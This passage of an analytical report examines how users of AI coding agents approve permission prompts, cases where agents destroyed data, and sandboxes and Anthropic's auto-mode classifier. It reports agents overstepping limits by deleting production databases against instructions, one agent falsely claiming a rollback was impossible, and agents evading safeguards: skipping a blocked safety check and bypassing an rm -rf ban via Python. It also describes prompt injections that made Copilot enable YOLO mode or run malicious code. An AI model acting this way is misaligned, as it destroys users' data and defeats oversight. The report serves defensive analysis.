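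Approval fatigue probably doesn't explain all of the 20% among newer users either. Some may have tired of the prompts within a few dozen sessions, but others probably brought the habit from another agent or never intended to approve each command.

### Did people watch instead?

In Anthropic's study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concluded that people start by approving each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, and with experience begin to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

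On this basis, Anthropic advised against rules that would require people to approve every action, because these would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". So it matters whether experienced users really watch more closely, and the rise from 5% to 9% is weak evidence that they do.

A longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. If someone interrupts at a steady rate of *r* times per minute of agent work, the chance that they interrupt a turn lasting *t* minutes is

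1 − e^(−*rt*).

For that chance to rise from 5% to 9%, *rt* has to grow from 0.051 to 0.094. Turns 1.8 times as long would therefore produce the whole increase, even if the user watched no more closely. Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Its post does not compare their turn lengths with those of newcomers.

The longest turns grew longer between late September 2025 and early January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, but that figure combines many new users with experienced ones, so it doesn't show whether a typical user's turns grew longer with practice.

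Another part of the increase may come from a change in how users object. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by answering "no" to a prompt. Without prompts, the same person has to press Escape, which counts as an interruption. The most useful figure would be the interruption rate in sessions that ran entirely without approval, but Anthropic reported the two trends separately, so the users who stopped approving each action may not be the ones who interrupted more.

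The reasons for interrupting also suggest that people were mostly directing the work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic did not list danger among the common reasons, although a correction may prevent harm.

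Developers gave a similar account in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

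Interruptions are also rare in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that even experienced users let the agent work uninterrupted more than 90% of the time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work, about 69% of it done with Claude Code. These developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate at the bottom of Anthropic's range. In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had stopped, which is too late to prevent a harmful command.

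Watching the agent has the same problem when a command runs quickly. A user can interrupt a ten-minute test run, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone reads it.

The longest turns probably get the least attention. In telemetry from spring 2026, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* put the 99.9th percentile of turn length for Claude Code at 94 minutes. Jellyfish, an analytics vendor, classed supervision as low when the user was active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of the shortest 90% of turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1%.

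Part of that gap exists because the same minute of typing is a smaller share of a longer turn. The telemetry also can't detect someone who reads the screen without touching the keyboard, or distinguish an interruption from a helpful addition. A turn can also be long because the agent is waiting rather than making independent decisions. One agent in Jellyfish Research's sample ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

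Anthropic saw a related pattern among the agents that its customers build through the API. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude inferred this involvement from the surrounding text and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treated the figures as upper bounds. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the tasks with the most actions tend to have the least human involvement.

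### Which users each percentage describes

In its August 2026 post on making auto mode the default, Anthropic published figures on saved permissions and bypass mode. The figures appear within a few lines of each other, so they are easy to misread as shares of one population.

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% had manually created an allow rule for Bash (the shell that runs the agent's commands) | Active command-line users in June 2026 | How Anthropic separated these rules from ones saved by a click |
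| 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python | Either all active command-line users or only those with a Bash rule | The wording permits both readings |
| 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash prompt | "Users", with no further definition | One click counts the same as constant use of bypass mode |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | Frequent users count many times |

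The two readings of the second row give very different totals. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users, then 48% of those users had a rule that amounts to permission for any command. That would be nearly everyone who wrote a Bash rule, since 49.5% of active users had one. If they are shares of the people with Bash rules, the total is about 24% of active users. Anthropic probably meant all active users, because 48% is so close to 49.5%.

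The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` and people who work in bypass mode all day, so it doesn't show that most users had turned off approval. A few very active people could account for much of the 25%, so it doesn't show that a quarter of users prefer bypass mode. Comparing the 25% with February's 40% doesn't show a decline either, because the February figure covered heavy users and counted any session that ran without manual approval.

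Anthropic added that "that share", apparently the share of users with a Bash allow rule, was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. The growth must slow down, because at that pace the share would reach 100% within a year.

Outside data confirm that broad rules were common months earlier. In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) reported on 18,470 Claude Code settings files it had collected from public GitHub repositories. Rules for Python appeared in 14.5% of the files and rules for Node.js, which runs JavaScript, in 14.4%. In 2.6% of the files, the rules let the agent open a shell and run any command in it.

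These shares are much lower than Anthropic's 43%, but they count projects rather than users. A developer who allowed Python in only one of ten projects would still count as a user with an interpreter rule. The sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep these local settings out of shared repositories. People who upload them by mistake may be careless about permissions too. UpGuard sells security products and has an interest in finding risks, though anyone could repeat its count.

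### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

An allow rule usually begins with a request that looks harmless. Suppose the agent wants to run `python3 report.py`, a small program that prints a table, and the user tells it not to ask again. The saved rule has to cover similar commands or the prompts will continue. According to UpGuard, Claude Code therefore often proposed rules that accept a command with any arguments, such as `Bash(python3:*)`, where the asterisk stands for whatever follows `python3`.

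The rule now also matches this command:

`python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('data')"`

The command deletes the folder `data` and everything inside. No prompt appears, because it starts with `python3`. A different Python program could read a private login key and send it to a stranger's server, or start other programs on the computer. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a user who approves `python3` has approved every program anyone could write in Python.

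A rule that allows Python can also let an agent bypass the user's other rules. For example, a rule forbidding the deletion command `rm` doesn't block the Python command above, because that command doesn't contain `rm`. UpGuard found deny rules of any kind in only 1.1% of the files, while 22.2% allowed `rm` with any arguments.

Some ordinary tools have the same weakness, though it is less obvious from their names. 29.0% of the files allowed unrestricted use of the file-search command `find`. Its `-exec` option runs another command on every file it finds, so a user who thinks they have approved only searching has also approved deleting, copying or uploading the results.

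Narrower rules are possible for some commands. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes how the coding agent OpenCode decides what "always allow" should cover. A dictionary of about 130 entries lists how many words identify each kind of command. For `git`, the version-control program, the number is two, so choosing "always allow" for a commit saves the rule `git commit *`, which doesn't allow `git push`. Such narrow rules are practical partly because OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default, which leaves fewer prompts to suppress.

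Counting words doesn't solve the problem with Python. Even a rule that allows only `python3 report.py` has the same gap as one for `npm test`, because the agent can edit the file before running it. A safe rule would have to consider the program's contents or limit what the program can access.

Claude Code ignores interpreter rules in auto mode because Anthropic considers them too broad. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that many users had written them "for convenience" and that leaving them active would have let the most damaging commands skip the second model's review. The rules stay in the settings file, so when the user switches back to manual approval, where a person is supposed to decide, the broadest saved permissions apply again.

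### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97% and wrote that such a high rate suggested many people were approving prompts reflexively. It acknowledged that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

That concession weakens the inference considerably, because when dangerous requests are rare, a high approval rate can go with almost any catch rate. The table compares four imaginary reviewers of the same 1,000 requests, 2 of which are dangerous.

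| Reviewer | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only danger | 0 | 2 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Refuses danger and also rejects some poor ideas | 28 | 2 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Rejects poor ideas but misses danger | 30 | 0 | 97.0% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The perfect reviewer approves more often than Claude Code's users did, and the two reviewers who match the users' 97% approval rate have opposite catch rates. If danger is this rare, at least 28 of the 30 refusals must be of harmless commands. People refuse those for good reasons, such as the agent choosing a clumsy method. Most refusals would then reflect how people guide the agent and be a poor measure of how well they protect themselves.

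The 2 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, since no one has published the true share. Anthropic's February study is rough evidence that serious actions are uncommon. About 0.8% of nearly a million API tool calls appeared irreversible, and many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are what the user wants. The dangerous share is probably higher among permission prompts than among all actions, because Claude Code runs read-only commands such as `ls` and `git status` without asking.

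The approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, meaning that refusals fell from 70 per 1,000 prompts to 30. The spread of allow rules can't explain this, because it should have lowered the approval rate. If new rules had removed 500 routine approvals from every 1,000 prompts in March, the same 70 refusals would have been 14% of the remaining 500, and the approval rate would have dropped to 86%. The rate would also have dropped when users who approved everything moved to bypass mode.

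The rise could have come from better agents proposing fewer actions that people wanted to refuse, or from users being less careful. Anthropic may also have counted differently the second time, since neither post describes the method. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A test with planted dangerous commands, like the one Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, directly measures how often people catch them.

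Anthropic published both approval rates in posts that presented auto mode as the better alternative. The company chose which numbers to release and what to compare them with, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* acknowledges that AI companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot programme in spring 2026, three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies on Claude usage data.

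### Trust, habit or a deadline

How much an approval is worth depends on why the person gave it. Someone who has checked an agent's work many times may have good reason to trust it with similar tasks. Someone who clicks from habit is no longer judging the action, and someone with a deadline may notice a risk and accept it anyway.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about these reasons. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, 12 of whom used Claude Code, and then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether the same patterns appeared. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers found participants through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

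Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also reported becoming less careful over time. The researchers thought this was probably an underestimate because people were describing their own behaviour. In another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which doesn't fully match the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully.

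All three motives appeared in the interviews. Some participants had become more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with a particular agent. In the survey, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to approve when they trusted the tool or its vendor. Approving became a habit for one interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first but found the requests so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading it.

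The study can't show how many approvals come from each motive, and one click may involve all of them. A developer might trust an agent after seeing no problems, but have seen none because they stopped checking. Salerno and colleagues concluded that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Claude Code's saved rules come close to doing so, because a user hurrying to meet a deadline may accept the prompt's offer to stop asking, and that choice then applies to every later session in the project.

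People do say they save their attention for riskier requests. In the same survey, 76.6% checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible only if the prompt shows the risk, and it doesn't always. For example, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but a saved rule for Python can give that access without mentioning data.

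The survey by Wu and colleagues casts more doubt on whether people ration their attention well. The researchers asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. But 64% often did so for at least one type, so a developer who is careful with most types may still approve another without close review.

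Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with closer review or more safeguards either. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy that developers granted in 11 kinds of work with how they approved the seven action types. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more actions without close review when they were still asked. Autonomy had no significant link with the use of any safeguard. These results are hard to reconcile with the hopeful version of Anthropic's reading, in which experienced users give up routine approval but stay alert.

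The researchers relied on what volunteer developers said about themselves, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. They treated every association as exploratory, so the results don't show that granting autonomy makes people careless.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who had heard of problems may also be more willing to admit that they skip close review. But developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm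 also reported approving six of the seven action types without close review more often than other developers did.

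## 2025 and 2026: damage done when prompts were off or approved unread

Zhong and colleagues compiled the broadest collection of cases in which agents did something wrong. They gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, and counted the user's review, or the lack of it, among the causes in 105 of them.

### What the 290 reports can show

Users filed 205 of the reports as GitHub issues. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of software vulnerabilities (11). The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, and tried to remove duplicates, although two entries appear to describe the same wiped drive.

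They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated ways to attack an agent), and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define the labels for causes and effects. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

Of the 105 reports that involved user review, 80 concerned automatic approval, typically because the user had turned on YOLO mode. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge the action. At least six reports belong to both groups. Model errors contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218. A single deletion can count under all three causes if the model chose the wrong folder, a filter missed the command and the user had turned off the prompts.

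The researchers counted causes across the whole collection, including the 83 weaknesses, so the 80 reports do not represent 80 disasters either. The collection includes a request for clearer warning labels on Claude Code's prompts and a complaint that Codex on Windows asked about every shell command.

Of the incidents and exploits where Zhong and colleagues could tell how reversible the harm was, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo. People probably post more often about files they can't get back, so these shares may overstate how bad a typical mistake is.

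The collection gives no rate of harm, because that would require knowing how many sessions went well. About 28% of the reports involved automatic approval, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that Anthropic said started in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that bypass mode adds almost no risk, because the reports come from many products over two years, and people who lose files after turning off the prompts may be too embarrassed to report it.

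Prompts that prevented damage are even less likely to appear in such a collection, because a user who refuses a command has no damage to report. In one report, however, a user asked GitHub's Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the permission prompt prevented the deletion.

### When the agent never asked

On 27 November 2025, a user of Google's Antigravity lost the contents of a whole drive. The user, publicly identified as Tassos M, had asked the agent to clear a project's cache, the temporary files that a program can rebuild. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), the agent ran this command instead:

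`rmdir /s /q d:\`

The command deletes everything on drive D, and its `/q` option turns off Windows' confirmation prompt. Antigravity didn't request confirmation either. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the user was working in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run terminal commands without approval. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* adds that the agent suggested recovery software, but the user said recovery largely failed.

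Zhong and colleagues attribute the deletion to a bug in handling quotation marks, which changed the path. If they are right, a prompt might have shown the correct folder while Windows deleted something else. Had the prompt shown `d:\`, a person would have had a good chance of noticing that it meant the whole drive.

Tassos M had chosen a mode without prompts, but other users expected prompts and didn't get them. According to one report in the collection, Claude Code's extension for VS Code approved every shell command without asking, even though the user's settings required approval. Security researchers found that text planted in a project could make Copilot change its own settings and turn on YOLO mode, so an attacker could start by removing the prompts.

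In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and had declared a freeze on all changes. SFist (2025) quotes one of his directives as "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted his live production database, which held the company's data.

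Lemkin's instruction sounded like per-action approval, but unlike a permission prompt, which the software enforces, an instruction in the conversation works only if the model follows it. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model did not follow an instruction. In 28 of them, the instruction was no longer in the model's input because the software had shortened the record of a long session to make room. Whether Replit's software also had a prompt that could have stopped the deletion is unconfirmed.

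The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried it anyway and recovered his data, according to Vanlightly. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The rollback limited the damage after the instruction had failed, but Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and never tried it.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to fix a minor problem in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing (Tom's Guide, *I guessed instead of verifying*). According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database volume at Railway, the hosting company (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing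 Instead Of Verifying'*). Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's interface erased the backups along with the volume.

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to realistically interrupt it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. It is unconfirmed which approval mode was on or whether Cursor showed a prompt. Even with a prompt, a person would have needed to notice that the token gave access to the live system. If the agent had described the step as a repair in staging, a user who trusted the description would have approved it.

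### When someone said yes

In the clearest example of rubber-stamping in the 290 reports, a Claude Code user working alongside the agent repeatedly approved its use of `rm -rf` on configuration files without ever reading the prompt. The command deletes folders without asking for confirmation. Most developers who read it would have been alarmed, so a more detailed display would probably have made no difference.

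Alexey Grigorev was paying more attention when he lost a production database in early 2026. He described the loss in detail in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He manages its servers with Terraform, a program that creates or deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description and keeps a state file listing what it has built. He also teaches Terraform, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the loss.

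1. He was setting up a second website from a new laptop and wanted it to share infrastructure with the first. Claude Code advised keeping the two apart, but he refused in order to save money.
2. Terraform's plan listed about a hundred things to create, when he expected five or six. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated everything as missing.
3. He noticed the number, but Claude Code was already carrying out the plan because he had turned off permission prompts. He stopped it partway.
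4. He told the agent to delete only the new resources, leave production alone and show him a list first.
5. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive that contained the old state file. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, and he didn't notice. Terraform's list now described the live system.
6. The agent suggested running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting the resources one at a time. He thought this made sense and agreed.

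The command deleted the database that held 2.5 years of records, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, still had a hidden copy, and Grigorev upgraded his support plan to get help. AWS took 24 hours to make the copy available, and he could then restore the database.

Claude Code showed no permission prompt, but Grigorev did approve the command in conversation. At step 3, he had the information he needed but no pause in which to act on it. There was a pause at step 6, but the proposal didn't list what Terraform would delete. The command `terraform destroy` looks the same whether the state file describes a few duplicate servers or an entire business's infrastructure. A list of the resources to be deleted would have given him a much better chance of noticing the database.

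Grigorev doesn't blame Claude. He told Rootly that he saw the command run and didn't stop it, and that his process should never have let the agent reach production. Companies have also held the person who gave permission responsible. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that AWS had an outage in December after engineers let Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Amazon called the outage "user error". That may be fair, but it leaves open whether the engineers had enough information to foresee the outage.

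Anthropic's staff had similar problems, according to the company's internal incident log. Besides the agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, the log lists one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster and another that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. When a safety check blocked a software release, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

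Anthropic attributes the first three to overeager help. Its published account doesn't give the approval mode or the damage in each case, so outsiders can't tell which of the three a person approved. It does show that staff caught some dangerous actions. To test its reviewing model, Anthropic collected 52 real examples of overeager behaviour from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The company didn't say how many came from refusals, so the examples don't show how often employees caught such actions.

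### When the command looked harmless

Reading a prompt carefully doesn't help if it leaves out the dangerous command. One report collected by Zhong and colleagues describes a Codex prompt that displayed only the first of several commands joined by `&&`, an operator that runs the next command if the previous one succeeds. The user could approve a harmless first command and unknowingly allow the others.

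Seeing the complete command doesn't always help either, because commands such as `npm test` and `python3 setup.py` don't show what code they will run. Security researchers showed that a file's name could carry instructions that led Copilot to run a malicious program, `setup.py`, which sent system files to an attacker's server.

Zhong and colleagues tested this kind of failure with 11 small projects in which an ordinary command had hidden destructive effects. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files, and in another, a packaging command removed the source code. A test program simulated the user and answered permission prompts by fixed rules.

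Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the program first and asked the user about it. Codex asked before running the commands outside its sandbox, but the researchers didn't count this as a success because the prompts didn't show the hidden effects. The test therefore measured what the agents noticed and what their prompts showed, not how a real person would have answered.

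The researchers then gave Claude Code a different file system they had built, YoloFS. It holds all changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and shows the agent which files changed after each command. Claude Code recognised and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal result, but the user could still reject the changes at the end. In one of these, a deployment script had deleted the original source folder.

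Showing people effects instead of commands also reduced the number of prompts. On 112 routine file tasks, users had to respond an average of 0.4 times with YoloFS and 0.9 times with Claude Code alone. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because no one can undo the leak of a password.

These results come from small projects designed to contain traps, so they don't predict how often agents would catch real damage. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's computer. The databases at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were on remote servers, so holding back local file changes would not have prevented their deletion.

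The three kinds of failure need different remedies. Requiring a prompt helps only when the agent didn't ask. If people approve without reading, more prompts may make the problem worse. If the command looks harmless, the prompt needs to show what the command will do, or the user needs a way to undo it. Grigorev's case combines the last two failures, because he readily approved a command without being able to see its effects.

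### What changed afterwards

Most of the documented responses limited what an agent could destroy or made recovery easier.

| Case | Permission prompt before the damage | What came back | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Unconfirmed; the user had told the agent to show changes first | The data, through a rollback | Replit separated databases and improved rollback |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | None, because Turbo mode was on | Very little | Google said it was investigating; any change is unconfirmed |
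| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | None, but the user agreed in conversation | The database, from a copy AWS held | Grigorev added deletion protection and independent backups, and took over destructive commands |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Replit's chief executive apologised to Lemkin. *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, from Geeks Around Globe, describes the company's changes, but it is a weak source and gives few details. Separating a development database from the live one would address the cause, because an agent working on the app could then delete only test data.

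Grigorev came closest to restoring per-action approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands and decided to review every plan and carry out destructive actions himself. He returned to manual control only for infrastructure, where changes are infrequent and Terraform can list their effects in advance, so this didn't bring back a long run of near-identical prompts.

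He also limited the damage another mistake could do. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, gave the new website its own Terraform project and set up a nightly backup that doesn't depend on the database. He kept both projects in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person. For anything serious, he recommended giving the agent no access to production, because he had read about a Codex agent that got around a ban on `rm -rf` by writing a Python program.

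Google's response to the Antigravity case is less clear. The product still showed some unavoidable confirmation dialogs in February 2026, when a user requested a "True YOLO Mode", but it is unconfirmed whether Google added any of them because of the wiped drive. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, another user claimed that Antigravity wiped their C drive on 21 July 2026. That report is unverified, and the two cases may have had different causes.

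Anthropic used its incident log to argue for auto mode and did not tell users to read more carefully. It did warn that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

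## 2025 to March 2026: sandboxes and a second model take the place of the prompt

Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic first added a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, so the user has less to approve. In March 2026 it added auto mode, which gives the approval decision to a second model. OpenAI and Cursor also use both a sandbox and a second model, but combine them differently.

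### What a sandbox restricts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced Claude Code's sandbox on 20 October 2025. The operating system prevents a sandboxed shell command from changing files outside the project folder and lets it reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each address against a list and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic considers both limits necessary because an agent with an open network connection could leak private login keys, and an agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox.

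The same limits apply to every program the command starts. This removes much of the difficulty with `npm test`, whose wording doesn't show what it will run. Whatever the script contains, it can't alter files elsewhere on the computer or contact an unapproved server.

That is also why the software can prompt the user less often. In the example session from the first section, the three test runs would need no prompt as long as the tests don't use the internet. Installing the library and pushing the change would still require one, unless the user had already approved the addresses involved.

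In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reported that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies were describing their own products, and the figures may not be directly comparable. A stop may not be the same as a prompt, and some Cursor users already had allowlists, which would have left the sandbox fewer prompts to remove. The remaining requests in Cursor were mostly for internet access, so they were probably more worth reading than the ones that disappeared.

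Cursor's users found the allowlist missing from version 2.0 because the company had decided to build a sandbox "rather than build extremely granular allowlist functionality", as it told them in *Agent Sandboxing*.

### Why sandboxes are hard to live with

In March 2026, Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Haugland similarly says that many terminal commands need unexpected privileges, even for a basic test or build, and that a simple sandbox would block them.

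In Cursor's internal tests, agents also had trouble with the sandbox and kept retrying a blocked command without changing its permissions. They recovered much better once the error message included the restriction responsible and, in some cases, a recommendation to ask for wider access. By February 2026, a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox. Haugland doesn't explain why the other two-thirds ran outside it, which could be due to the gradual release as much as users' preferences.

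A sandbox also can't block harmful uses of a permitted service while allowing harmless ones. If a user lets the agent contact a hosting company, the network limit allows both a status check and the deletion of a database. The losses at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS happened on hosting companies' servers.

Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic released with the sandbox, also limits the agent's access to credentials. It runs each session on a remote machine and keeps the user's real GitHub login outside that machine. When the agent pushes a change, a proxy checks that the change is going to the configured branch before attaching the login. This fixed rule replaces part of the review that the user would have done at a permission prompt.

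The code editor Zed began sandboxing its agent's terminal and web requests by default. Its developers argued that users can't rely on an agent to judge which actions they would approve of, a judgement that auto mode leaves to a model.

### One tool call in auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for companies on the Team plan. It called the feature a "middle path" between asking for approval constantly and never asking, but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

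The second model is a classifier that allows or blocks actions, though many actions never reach it.

1. **Safe list and user rules.** Claude Code immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Narrow allow rules, for example for a code formatter, also still work. Auto mode ignores the broad ones for interpreters and similar tools.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These run without review. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect them later through version control, and skipping the classifier saves time.
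3. **Fast stage.** The classifier receives everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the computer. It answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it allows the action, the action runs.
4. **Reasoning stage.** If the fast stage objects, the model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Only the final instruction differs, so the software can reuse most of the earlier computation.
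5. **Refusal.** If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person to decide. In an automated script, where there is nobody to ask, it ends the run.

In the example session, the edit to `auth.ts` would go through unreviewed, while the test commands would go to the classifier and presumably pass. The library installation is less certain to pass. According to extracts from the default rules that Willison (2026) published in *Auto mode for Claude Code* on launch day, the agent may install packages that the project already lists, but this exception doesn't cover packages it picks itself. The rules also block pushes straight to the repository's main branch but allow pushes to the branch the agent is working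 on. The installation and the push are therefore the steps that auto mode might block, though in Manual mode their prompts look much like the other four.

Agents that delegate work need further checks. When the main agent gives a helper agent a task, the task looks like a user request within the helper's session, so the classifier reviews it before the handoff. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

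### How the classifier reads consent

The classifier first checks an action against more than twenty block rules. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier then looks for an exception, and finally considers whether the user authorised the action.

By default, Claude Code's trusted area covers only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. A company's own cloud storage and internal services count as external until an administrator adds them.

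Consent must also come from the user's messages, and anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user approves it. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for an action, and the results of earlier tool calls, because these may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results before the main agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users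 had plainly requested.

Without results, the classifier can't always identify where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the agent could have looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep planted text away from the classifier.

The instructions also tell the classifier to judge an action by its real effect, not just its wording. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier is supposed to consider what the script does. It treats several commands joined by `&&` as one action, so it has the full command text that was missing from the Codex prompt described in the previous section.

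### What Anthropic measured in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on artificial attempts to leak data. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for both stages together, calculated from the published rates.

| Test set | Error counted | Fast stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
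| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting the number of blocked actions from about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary ones to about 40. But it also more than doubles the number of real overeager actions that the classifier misses, because its reasoning overturns some correct decisions to block.

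The 17% rests on very few cases. It corresponds to about 9 misses among 52 actions, and the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, is

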